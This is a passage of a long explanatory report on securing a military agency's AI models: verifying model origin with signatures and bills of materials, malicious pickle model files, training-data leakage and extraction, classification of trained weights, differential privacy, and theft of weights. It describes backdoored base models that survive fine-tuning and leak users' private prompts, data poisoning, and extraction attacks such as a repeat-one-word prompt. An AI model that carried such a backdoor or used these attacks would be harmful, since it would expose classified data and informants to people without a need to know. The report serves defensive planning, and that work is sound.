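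Secure by Design is in the most awkward position, because it relies on an owner answering for a flaw she may have had no way to find. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for how much damage a bad model could do. She can decide, for instance, whether mechanics must check a recommended part against the manual before installing it, and whether the model may order parts by itself.

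## Can records of origin and signatures make up for what inspection misses?

If the maintenance agency can't rule out a backdoor by examining its base model, it can instead check who released the model, whether anyone has changed it since, and what went into it. Cryptography works very well for the first two checks. The third depends on records that the developer has to keep and be willing to share, and most developers share little.

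### Hashes, signatures and build records

SHA-256, the most common method of computing a cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer publishes the model's hash, the agency can compute the hash of its downloaded copy and check that the two match.

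A hash alone won't stop an attacker who controls the web page, because he can replace the file and the hash together. The developer can guard against this by adding a digital signature. She creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. She then computes the model's hash and signs it with the private key. The agency recomputes the hash from its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Without the private key, an attacker can't make a matching signature for an altered file. The scheme fails if someone steals the private key or if the agency accepts a false public key, so the agency should get the public key through a different channel from the model.

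A language model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the table for splitting text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a tool for signing them together. It hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so nobody can swap even one file unnoticed.

A signed build record covers an earlier stage, when the program is produced. The build system records the hashes of the inputs, the instructions it followed and the hash of the result, then signs the record with its own key. A recipient checks the signature, confirms that the result's hash matches the file received, and compares the inputs with those expected.

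Another OpenSSF project, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades how far to trust these records. At build level 1 a record exists, but the developer could have made it up. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps the signing key out of developers' reach and prevents one build from interfering with another. For a model, the build is the training run. A level 3 record of that run would be hard to forge, but no build level requires the training data to be clean.

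### From the publisher to the classified network

If everyone cooperated, the agency's base model would pass through these checks:

| Handover | Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to model hub | The developer signs the manifest before uploading | Anything that happened before signing, including poisoned training data |
| Hub to the agency's download machine | Staff recompute the hashes and check the developer's signature | A thief signed the model with the developer's key |
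| Download machine to classified network | A second person recomputes the hashes on the classified side and compares them with a signed list | An insider altered the files before signing the list |
| Base model to fine-tuned model | The training system signs a record of the base model, reports, code and new weights | Someone poisoned the reports before the system hashed them |
| Model store to live servers | The servers load only models with a valid signature from the agency | The agency approved a bad model |

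The developer's signature no longer matches the files once the agency converts them to another format or rounds the weights. The agency then has to sign a record that links the old hash to the new one and names the tool that made the change. Some signing tools also check a public log on the internet. A classified network can't reach that log, so staff have to bring the proof of the log entry across with the model.

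For the last handover, the agency needs a list of the versions it has approved. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security center (NCSC-NZ) and its allies, recommends keeping such a registry and testing each new version before adding it. With monthly retraining, the agency would add about twelve entries a year.

These checks take little effort, and they would expose a hub operator or an intruder who swapped the model on its way to the agency. They are less useful if the intruder has taken over the signing process. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM's build process published a release in the project's name, and an automatic signature from that process might have made the release look more trustworthy.

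### Files that run code when loaded

A correctly signed model file can still run malicious code on the machine that opens it, even before anyone has asked the model a question. Pickle, Python's usual method of saving objects, stores a model as instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild it. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that opens a network connection or runs a system command.

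A SafeTensors file contains a header with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It is safer than pickle because the loader copies the numbers into memory and has no code to execute. Avoiding pickle isn't quite enough, though, because attackers can also abuse legitimate operations in TensorFlow's model format to leak files or open a command line (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*).

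Pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the models it studied on Hugging Face came only in pickle form, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Publishers who switch to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so the agency also has to make sure its software loads the SafeTensors file.

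Newer uploads may be safer. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular, recently created repositories and found pickle files in only 929 (9.3%). Hugging Face had labeled 8,859 of those files, 5,840 as "safe", 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as "unsafe". An official can act on a "safe" or "unsafe" label, but a third of the labeled files are marked "caution", which is harder to act on.

Files that contain malicious code seem to be rare. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were on Hugging Face, where they made up about one in 2,600 of the models scanned. Ali and Case describe two of them as real-world malware. One of these gave its author remote control of the victim's computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before anyone detected it.

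Of the 41, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks, detected 56%. Three other scanners detected 29%, 80% and 93%. These rates may be too generous, since the 41 include only models that Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, had caught. They also compared tools on an older test set of 84 malicious and 252 clean files:

| Tool | Malicious files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|
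| PickleBall | 0 (0%) | 51 (20%) |
| ModelAudit | 2 (2%) | 91 (36%) |
| PickleScan | 5 (6%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelScan | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelShield | 37 (44%) | 0 (0%) |

Two further tools flagged every clean file. ModelShield runs each model in isolation and watches what it does to the computer. Its 37 misses overstate its weakness, because 23 of those files did no harm when run, and most of the 23 only printed text. Others were broken or needed software that the test machine lacked. But a malicious file that waits for a particular date or network would also look harmless, as a backdoored model does until it meets its trigger.

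At PickleScan's 6% false-alarm rate, scanning 105,000 models would produce more than 6,000 false alarms, a serious problem for a public hub. The agency might import only five models a year, so it could investigate every alarm by hand. It would be better, though, to refuse pickle files or convert them on an isolated machine, and use scanners as a second check.

### What the allied agencies advise

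The May 2025 guide from the NSA and its partners applies signatures to training data. The owner of a dataset signs the original, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. A ledger that nobody can erase keeps the history. Before each training run, the system checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

This would have helped with the labelers' shared password. If each labeler had a personal signing key, an intruder with only the password could change forty answers but couldn't sign them, and the next training run would stop. A bribed labeler could still sign false answers, but investigators would know who had signed them.

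For datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, the agencies want publishers to attach a hash to every item so that anyone downloading the data can detect and discard pages that have changed. By the guide's estimate, buying enough expired web domains to poison such a dataset often costs an attacker about $1,000, and in some cases $60.

Hashes don't work for text that a crawler gathers directly from the web, because there is no checked original to compare it with. Much of a language model's training text is gathered this way. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting a piece of information only if it appears on many sites, and they advise organizations that can't check crawled data properly to avoid using it for now.

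They recommend that the buyer of a ready-made base model ask for a formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised data. An honest developer could sign this for a model with a backdoor nobody had noticed, because it covers only data known to be compromised.

The guide recommends adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but later experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues suggest that this may not help and can even strengthen a backdoor.

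The May 2025 guide is still in its first version, but in March the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded its guidance on the rest of the supply chain with seven partner agencies, each from a different country. The new text, which NCSC-NZ also publishes, warns that hashes and signatures verify a dataset only "against the source" and don't reveal changes made before publication. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which the developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can assemble it and compare the result. This works well for software but rarely for models, because repeated training runs don't give identical weights.

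### What the Pentagon now requires

The Department of War made some of this compulsory on September 8, 2026, with its instruction on Accelerated Mission Software. All software on its networks now needs machine-readable evidence of its components, security and build integrity. The department's build processes must generate records of origin and a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody. Authorizing officials are supposed to accept this evidence from one another instead of repeating assessments. A team considering outside software must look at whether the publisher signs releases and supports reproducible builds.

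The instruction requires teams to record AI models and significant datasets only if they are "used to generate or test software". That plainly includes a chatbot that writes code, but it is much less clear whether the rule covers the maintenance model's own training data. The instruction doesn't define "significant", and its definition of software mentions instructions, source code and design material but not weights.

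A careful official would ask for the training data's history anyway, since DoD's AI guide calls for a model's training background. But a reluctant supplier could argue that the instruction doesn't require that history.

### Bills of materials for models

Two formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. An entry for the maintenance model could list its version, hash and base model, the datasets used in each round of training, and its known weaknesses.

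Such a list won't reveal a backdoor, but it can speed up the response to one, as it does with flawed software libraries. If researchers find poisoned samples in a public dataset, the agency can look up every model trained on it.

The security agencies of the G7 countries have agreed on what an AI bill of materials should contain. Their list, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May, includes a hash for each model and dataset and details of how people collected, cleaned and labeled the data. Authors may enter "unknown" for some items, such as the hash of a model they can't access. The group says the list isn't mandatory and a bill of materials isn't sufficient by itself.

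Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48 fields and object that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organizations to fill in consistently. They want industry and government to agree on a smaller set first. Allied agencies have meanwhile updated their general software baseline, and the new version also applies to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

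Suppliers rarely publish enough information to complete even a modest bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. That average overstates how much suppliers publish, because every model got full marks for basic fields such as the document's format and serial number, and the lowest score was therefore 47.

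Developers named a dataset for only 39% of the models and gave training settings for 25%. The section on a model's behavior, training and limits was on average 20% complete. The tool may overlook details in linked papers, so developers probably disclose somewhat more. But naming a dataset is much easier than providing its hash and history. An official who required only dataset names would still have to reject about three in five of these models.

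### Proving what a model learned from

Suppose an employee of the base model's developer secretly adds 250 poisoned documents to the training data. The developer, unaware of this, hashes the data, trains the model, signs it and publishes a full bill of materials. Every signature in the table above is valid, and the bill of materials lists the right dataset with the right hash. The agency can trace its model to that exact dataset, but it can't tell from these records that the data is poisoned.

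A dishonest developer could also list one dataset and train on another. Erfan and colleagues summarize several systems that researchers have built to prevent this. AIBoMGen creates and signs the bill of materials during training, so nobody has to rely on a description the developer writes afterwards. Atlas, Laminator and AICert use hardware security features to certify how a model was made. AICert, for example, ties the training settings and the hashes of the data to the finished model.

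These systems have to be in place before training starts, so they can't provide a training history for the base model the agency has already downloaded. The agency must also trust the hardware maker. The record should include the random numbers used in training, because the dishonest company in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues used the promised data and method and tampered only with the random numbers. The developer and the customer could choose the seed for these numbers together.

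Without special hardware, the most direct proof of a model's origin is to repeat its training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, repeating the training would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost almost $9 million at $2 per chip-hour.

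Spot checks cost less. The developer could save the model at 1,000 points during training and let an inspector repeat ten randomly chosen stretches of training between those points, for about $90,000. If the developer had used undeclared data in 100 of the stretches, the inspector would have about a 65% chance of repeating at least one. If only one stretch had used such data, the chance would be 1%. The inspector would also have to allow for small rounding differences between machines, which could hide a subtle change, and the developer would have to show the inspector the data. Cryptographic proofs could keep the data secret, but producing one takes far more computation than the training itself.

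The agency's own fine-tuning, by contrast, is cheap enough to repeat. If its 200,000 reports average 500 tokens each, one pass over them with the same 70-billion-weight model takes about 29 chip-hours, or roughly $60 at the same price. Even if classified computing costs ten times as much, a second team could redo the fine-tuning every month from the signed inputs and compare the two models' answers.

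## Can operational data be used in training without leaking?

The maintenance agency keeps a full record of its fine-tuning, so it knows which 200,000 reports went into the model, but not which of them the model could repeat. A planner allowed to read patrol reports from only one province could ask about a road and get a sentence from another province's report that mentions an informant he isn't supposed to know about.

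Supporters of training on operational data accept some of this risk because a general model hasn't been trained on the agency's abbreviations, its equipment or the way its patrols write. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, German (2026) quotes former CIA analyst Emily Harding, who calls the choice a "Catch-22". The model needs enough data to do its job, but with too much it holds more information than it should.

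There is little public evidence for the benefit. *DOMBA* (2024), a proposal for access control in language models, offers some indirect support. In its experiments, models trained separately on each access level's documents were substantially less useful because each had less to learn from. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had already raised the worry about leaks, describing a hypothetical chatbot that reveals classified facts about NASA's security after inferring them from a mass of documents. The paper said researchers still had to establish how likely this was.

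### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a passage if its weights hold enough of the passage to reproduce it. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives two ways to make this precise. Under the first, a tester splits each training text into an opening and a continuation, gives the model the opening, and checks whether the output contains information from any of the continuations. The second, counterfactual memorization, compares models that trained on a text x with models that didn't:

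mem(x) = average performance on x with x in the training data − average performance on x without it

Suppose half the agency's reports end with "no further action required". A model could complete that sentence in a report it had never seen, so the difference between models trained with and without the report would be close to zero. For a sentence naming an informant, the difference could be large. Measuring this takes many training runs, but each takes only about 29 chip-hours, so the agency could run twenty.

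Extraction means getting a model to output a passage from its training data. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, it produces the full passage about 0.5% of the time, and an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of seeing it. At 30% per token, the probability is below one in 10²⁶, and no practical number of tries would help. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that most evaluations query the model only once or always take its likeliest output. A single random sample would usually miss the passage with the 0.5% chance.

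Tests can also overstate leakage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows ChatGPT repeating a *Star Trek* quotation on request, then repeating a piece of original prose just as well, because both texts were in the prompt. The paper therefore recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. The agency could hold back 1,000 reports for this purpose. If the model appears to leak those as often as the reports it trained on, the test is measuring something other than memorization.

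Membership inference is an attempt to determine only whether a particular text was in the training data. Models usually assign higher probability to text they trained on than to similar text they didn't, so an attacker can compare the probability of the text in question with that of similar texts. This can do harm even if the model never repeats the text. For example, someone with a patrol report that may be forged could learn that it is genuine.

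To measure the risk in advance, testers plant invented phrases called canaries in the training data and check whether the model assigns them a higher probability than similar phrases that were not in the data. The usual score is exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(rank), where N is the number of possible phrases and rank is the canary's place when all N are sorted from most to least probable. For a false six-digit gate code, N is one million. If the planted code ranks first, exposure is about 20. If it ranks in the middle, exposure is 1, about what chance would give.

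### How much comes out

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) estimates that language models may memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. These are averages for particular models and extraction methods. If they applied to the maintenance model, and each report counted as one sequence, the model would have memorized between 200 and 20,000 reports, a range too wide to plan with.

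*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes the classic attack, in which an attacker has a model write large amounts of text and then uses membership inference to pick out likely training passages. Researchers who tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, checked 1,800 candidates and confirmed 604 as memorized. A later team told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it print other text instead. The team extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data with about $200 worth of queries.

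Memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in training, and the amount of context the attacker supplies. The agency can control how many times a text appears. If it mixes old reports into each month's training so that the model doesn't forget them, a report from January will have gone through training twelve times by December.

Results for fine-tuned models, which matter most here, are mixed. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters were "highly resistant" to extraction, even under relaxed criteria for memorization. This is encouraging because adapters are the cheapest way to fine-tune. But in the standard version of this test, the attacker starts with a nearly empty prompt and collects whatever the model writes. A mechanic who knows the first line of a report could use it as the prompt, which is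 a much better starting point.

A dishonest base-model developer can recover far more of the data used in fine-tuning. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat their training prompts when given a special instruction, as such a developer could before publishing a model. This backdoor survived fine-tuning on a victim's 5,000 private samples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the private prompts word for word with only ordinary access to the fine-tuned models, and 94.9% in more favorable conditions. The maintenance agency would need to worry about this even if its staff made no mistakes, because a valid signature on the base model wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

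Fine-tuning can also bring back text from earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorized. Chatbots rarely print training data in response to standard extraction methods, but the training that shapes their behavior only hides the memorized text. If the agency drops a sensitive report from October's training set, a model built from June's model may still hold it.

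Diffusion language models, a newer kind of model, can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so an attacker who has the beginning and end of a report can ask for the middle. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests this attack on fine-tuned models, and also whether someone who knows a model's answer can recover the user's private question. Planners' questions may be as sensitive as the reports, since they show which roads a unit intends to use.

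### Are the weights themselves secret?

American rules make it hard to argue that weights trained on classified data need no classification just because nobody can read a secret by looking at the file. Under Executive Order 13526, "generating in new form" information that is already classified counts as derivative classification, so the new material takes on the source's marking. If a user can get a Secret sentence out of the weights, the weights contain that sentence in a new form. The British rule in JSP 936 has the same result.

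This choice is cautious but restrictive. Ten Secret reports among 200,000 would make the whole model Secret, so the agency couldn't share it with an unclassified depot or send it to the base model's developer for repair. An official might accept a lower marking if extraction tests found nothing, but those tests would rule out only the attacks that the testers tried.

Even a model trained only on unclassified reports may warrant a higher classification level under the order's rule on compilations. For example, one report might say that a depot ordered forty cold-weather pumps, another that a unit canceled leave in January, and a third that a contractor is repairing a mountain road. An analyst would once have had to find all three, but a model can connect them for anyone who asks the right question. Removing any one of them from the training data might not be enough to hide what they reveal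 together.

Military and intelligence agencies require people to have both clearance and a need to know before they read classified information, meaning that their job depends on it. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's AI assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst working on Iraq could ask for the names of informants in China. Raymond has an interest in the argument because he runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for systems that avoid this kind of training, but he is right that a model's weights don't restrict information according to who is asking.

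Protections that sort reports by marking also depend on correct markings, and many markings are wrong. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) cites an official notice that describes high error rates and frequent over-classification. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the pilot in October, and it will use AI tools to help classify information. Better labels would make training safer, but Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security warned that such a system could also misclassify information faster than people do. He also warned that faster declassification could let an adversary piece together secrets from the released data.

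An agency may also need to get rid of a model. Suppose it discovers in August that a Top Secret report was in June's training data. Deleting the report from the database does not change the model's weights. *AdapterSwap* (2024) points out that existing models have no mechanism for removing all knowledge of one example, so full removal requires retraining. The agency can repeat the fine-tuning from the clean base model without the report, which takes little compute. It also has to find every copy of the June, July and August models, including backups, versions with rounded weights and copies saved during training. Encrypting all of them from the start makes this easier, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, but the agency would still have to find any unencrypted copy that somebody forgot.

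### Protections and their costs

Each of these measures protects the data at a different point:

| Protection | How it works | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in an accredited facility | Reports and weights stay on machines approved for their level | Scarce secure space and cleared staff | Users inside can get reports they have no need to know |
| Removing or masking data | Reviewers or software delete sensitive reports or details before training | Reviewers' time, and a less knowledgeable model | Context gives away the masked detail |
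| Separate model per level | Each model trains only on what its users may read | More models, with less data for each | Users at one level may have different needs to know |
| Retrieval with access checks | The model gets only documents that the user may open | Accurate permissions and a good search system | Wrong labels, or a log that stores the documents |
| Federated learning | Each site trains on its own data and shares only changes to the weights | Heavy network traffic and coordination | The combined model still memorizes |
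| Confidential computing | The processor keeps data encrypted in memory, out of the host's reach | Special hardware and trust in its maker | The finished model reveals data in its answers |
| Differential privacy | Training limits and blurs each record's influence | Accuracy and computing time | The model learns facts that many records share |

Accredited facilities, federated learning and confidential computing control who can see the data during training, but not what users can learn from the model afterward. An agency mainly worried about the cloud company's administrators may find confidential computing worth the money, but it won't help with the planner and the informant. Federated learning suits bases that aren't allowed to pool their reports. But each site would have to send 140 gigabytes per exchange for a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, unless it trained only a small adapter.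 Staff at an air-gapped base would have to carry the files by hand.

Masking works well for details that nobody needs. The maintenance agency can blank out mechanics' names and lose very little. It can't mask part numbers, because the model exists to recommend parts. In patrol reports, a date, a valley and a unit may together identify an informant even if the informant's name is masked.

The agency could concentrate its reviewers on the reports that a model is most likely to memorize. Earlier methods for finding these reports required partly training the model first. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds them before the new model is trained, using features of the base model and the results of one earlier fine-tuning run. With monthly retraining, the agency always has an earlier run to use. Reviewers might still miss a damaging report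 that the method ranks as low-risk.

Training separate models is the clearest way to keep data apart, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of compartments. Ten compartments of information have 1,023 possible combinations of access, and each might need its own model. AdapterSwap needs only ten low-rank adapters, because it trains one per compartment and combines those for the data a user may see. A compartment can then be deleted by deleting its adapter.

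DOMBA needs only two models. It splits the documents between them by access level, and the combined system is likely to produce a word only if both models give it a high probability. If one model gives an informant's code name a 40% probability and the other gives it 0.001%, the combined probability stays low. The protection weakens if reports from both halves mention the name, which is quite possible for an informant who works with several units.

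Other designs keep everything in one model and control what comes out. *SudoLM* (2024) trains a model to use privileged knowledge only if the prompt contains a secret key, and to refuse otherwise. The key works much like a backdoor trigger, and anyone who steals it or gets around the refusals has access to everything. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes a monitor that reads each request, an allocator that sets how much of the model's ability the user may have, and an enforcer that restricts the model's internal computations to match. But the weights are the same for every user, so such controls wouldn't justify a lower classification.

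Retrieval avoids most of these problems by not training on the secrets. In German's description, the Iraq analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library that holds only documents her clearance covers and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers. Such systems often erase the questions and answers when the session ends. A search about China returns nothing because the library has no documents on China. If her duties change, an administrator changes her permissions and the next search reflects it, whereas changing her permissions would have no effect on a model already trained on the documents.

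Even with retrieval, a model can combine ten documents that the user is allowed to open into a conclusion that she isn't allowed to have. Retrieval also can't teach the model a skill, so a general model that has never learned to read the agency's shorthand may misread the report it finds.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is the only protection in the table with a mathematical guarantee about the finished model. It compares training on a dataset D with training on D′, which is the same except for one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

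Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that adding or removing one report hardly changes the probabilities of the possible models, so nobody can learn much about that report from the model. δ (delta) allows a small chance that this limit fails. It must be much smaller than one divided by the number of reports, because with 200,000 reports, δ = 1/200,000 would permit a method that publishes one randomly chosen report in full.

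Differentially private training works out how each report would change the model's weights and shrinks any change above a set size. It then sums the changes from a batch of reports and adds enough random noise to hide any single contribution. The noise also hides some of what the agency wants the model to learn. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model trained from scratch this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Fine-tuning this way should reduce performance less, since the base model already has its general abilities.

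With δ = 0, differential privacy limits how much a model can change an attacker's odds that a report was in the training data. If the attacker starts with even odds, the model can raise them to at most e^ε to 1. That is a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. If the attacker starts at 1%, the limits are 2.7% and 97%. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits, so a model with ε = 8 may be quite safe in practice, but the mathematical guarantee alone gives an official almost no basis for approving it.

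The guarantee also applies to each record separately, so it is weaker for a secret that appears in several. If k reports mention the same informant, the limit for the whole group is kε. At ε = 1 per report, a fact in eight reports has the same protection as a fact in one report at ε = 8. The agency could treat all reports about one informant as a single record, but it would have to identify them all, including any that describe him without naming him.

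Differential privacy deliberately lets a model learn what many records have in common, which an army may need to keep secret. If 3,000 reports show that a certain pump fails in extreme heat, mechanics need the model to learn this, but an enemy could use the same fact to work out when the fleet is weakest. Differential privacy was designed for cases like medical research, in which the patients are private and the conclusion is public.

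### Plans and contracts in 2026

In early 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the data in an accredited data center. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. The department planned to try unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the trained models would be separate versions for military use.

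Separate versions would keep secrets out of the companies' public products, but cleared users with no need to know could still get those secrets. The accounts don't mention any access control inside the models.

Companies are building places where such training could happen. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July agreement to put CoreWeave's AI cloud inside facilities accredited for classified intelligence. Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle the accreditation.

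Commercial models already run on classified networks, mostly without learning from the data there. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of that work to other companies' models after a contract dispute. The need to switch suppliers is an underrated argument for retrieval, because a document library also works with the next supplier's model. An agency that had trained the old model on classified data would have to train the new one too and destroy the old weights.

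The department also offers military versions of commercial chatbots for unclassified work on its shared AI platform, GenAI.mil, which has recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT Mil and Grok, approved for sensitive unclassified data at impact level 5, joined Google's Gemini there in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", but the features it lists, such as chat, files and custom assistants, don't require training on military data. Training a single model on everything those users upload would give it far more information than any one of them is allowed to read.

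Pentagon contracts allow some data to flow from the government to AI companies. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted, for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies may receive benchmark datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, and the contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". Benchmarks are meant for testing, but a company that tunes its model to do well on one has in effect trained on it.

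*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract asked for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected that language and that the final agreement doesn't include it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If the military does want models that rarely refuse, it will have a harder time using protections like SudoLM's, which work by refusing.

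The Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction is stricter about outside training. It bars staff from entering nonpublic code, configuration scripts or schematics into AI services that the department hasn't approved. Harper reports that officials want contracts for approved services to guarantee that suppliers won't share government data and prompts or use them to train any model outside the department. These terms are meant for services used in the department's own software development, so the maintenance agency should write them into its cloud contract rather than assume they apply. They wouldn't prevent the department from training its own models on the same data.

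Such a guarantee is hard to check, but canaries can help. The agency could put 100 invented part numbers into its prompts, set aside another 100 that it never uses, and test the supplier's next public model on both lists. If the model assigned clearly higher probability to the numbers from the prompts, that would be strong evidence of a breach. Finding no difference would prove little, because models often fail to memorize text that appears only once in their training data.

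### Testing training against retrieval

Much of the dispute depends on how much better a model gets from training on operational data and how much more it then leaks. Nobody has published either figure for a real military task. An agency could measure both in one experiment by building three versions of the same base model: one with retrieval only, one fine-tuned, and one fine-tuned with differential privacy. Mechanics and planners would then grade the answers to several hundred new questions without knowing which version wrote them.

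Before training, the testers would invent 900 facts. They would plant 300 in one report each and 300 in ten reports each, and keep the other 300 out of the data as a comparison. Attackers would get ordinary accounts, the opening lines of reports and thousands of tries. In a second round they would get the model's weights, since a thief might have those. If they recovered none of the 300 facts in a planted group, the agency could be 95% confident that the leak rate for similar facts and attacks was below 1%.

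If retrieval came within a point or two of the fine-tuned model, there would be little reason to put secrets into weights. If fine-tuning did much better and the attackers recovered planted facts no more often than they guessed the comparison facts, most of the objection to fine-tuning would no longer hold, at least for users with the same need to know. The result will probably differ by task. Retrieval can answer a mechanic's question about a pump by finding the right document, but a model that has to recognize a vehicle in a blurred radar image can't look up the answer and will have to train on similar images.

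## Can a model be protected from theft once it is deployed?

An agency that trains a model on secret reports has to guard the model for as long as any copy exists. A thief can copy the weights, build an imitation by querying the model and copying its responses, or capture a machine that stores it.

Copying the maintenance model's weights requires access to a machine that stores them. A cloud administrator, an engineer who runs the monthly retraining, or a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the network could have that access. Since the base model is free, a thief would mainly gain whatever classified text he could extract from the copy.

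In distillation, an attacker asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The attacker needs only a valid account, but the imitation is usually weaker than the original and can contain only the secrets that appeared in the answers. Everyone with an account on the agency's closed network has a clearance, so the attacker would have to be a cleared user or use a stolen login.

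Capture mainly threatens models in the field. A drone that recognizes vehicles without a radio link must carry its model on board. If the drone crashes in enemy territory, whoever finds it can take it apart in their own laboratory, with no guards and no time limit. They may recover the weights of that one model, along with any training data it has memorized.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the current thinking about weight theft goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the report, which lists 38 routes to a model's weights in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, while others include bribery, listening to a computer's radio emissions, and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device.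 With the experts' help, RAND rated how feasible each route is for five classes of attacker. It judged that eight routes were probably feasible only for the two most capable classes, which consist mostly of states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
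|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets users work with weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, encrypted memory |
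| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret information |

Higher levels also require more independent layers of defense, from two at SL3 to eight at SL5. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because an attacker who can't get past the encryption may find an unprotected backup. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

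There has been some progress since, though mostly in planning. In the 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the nonprofit SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. This was an informed guess, because the companies don't publish their security levels. The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

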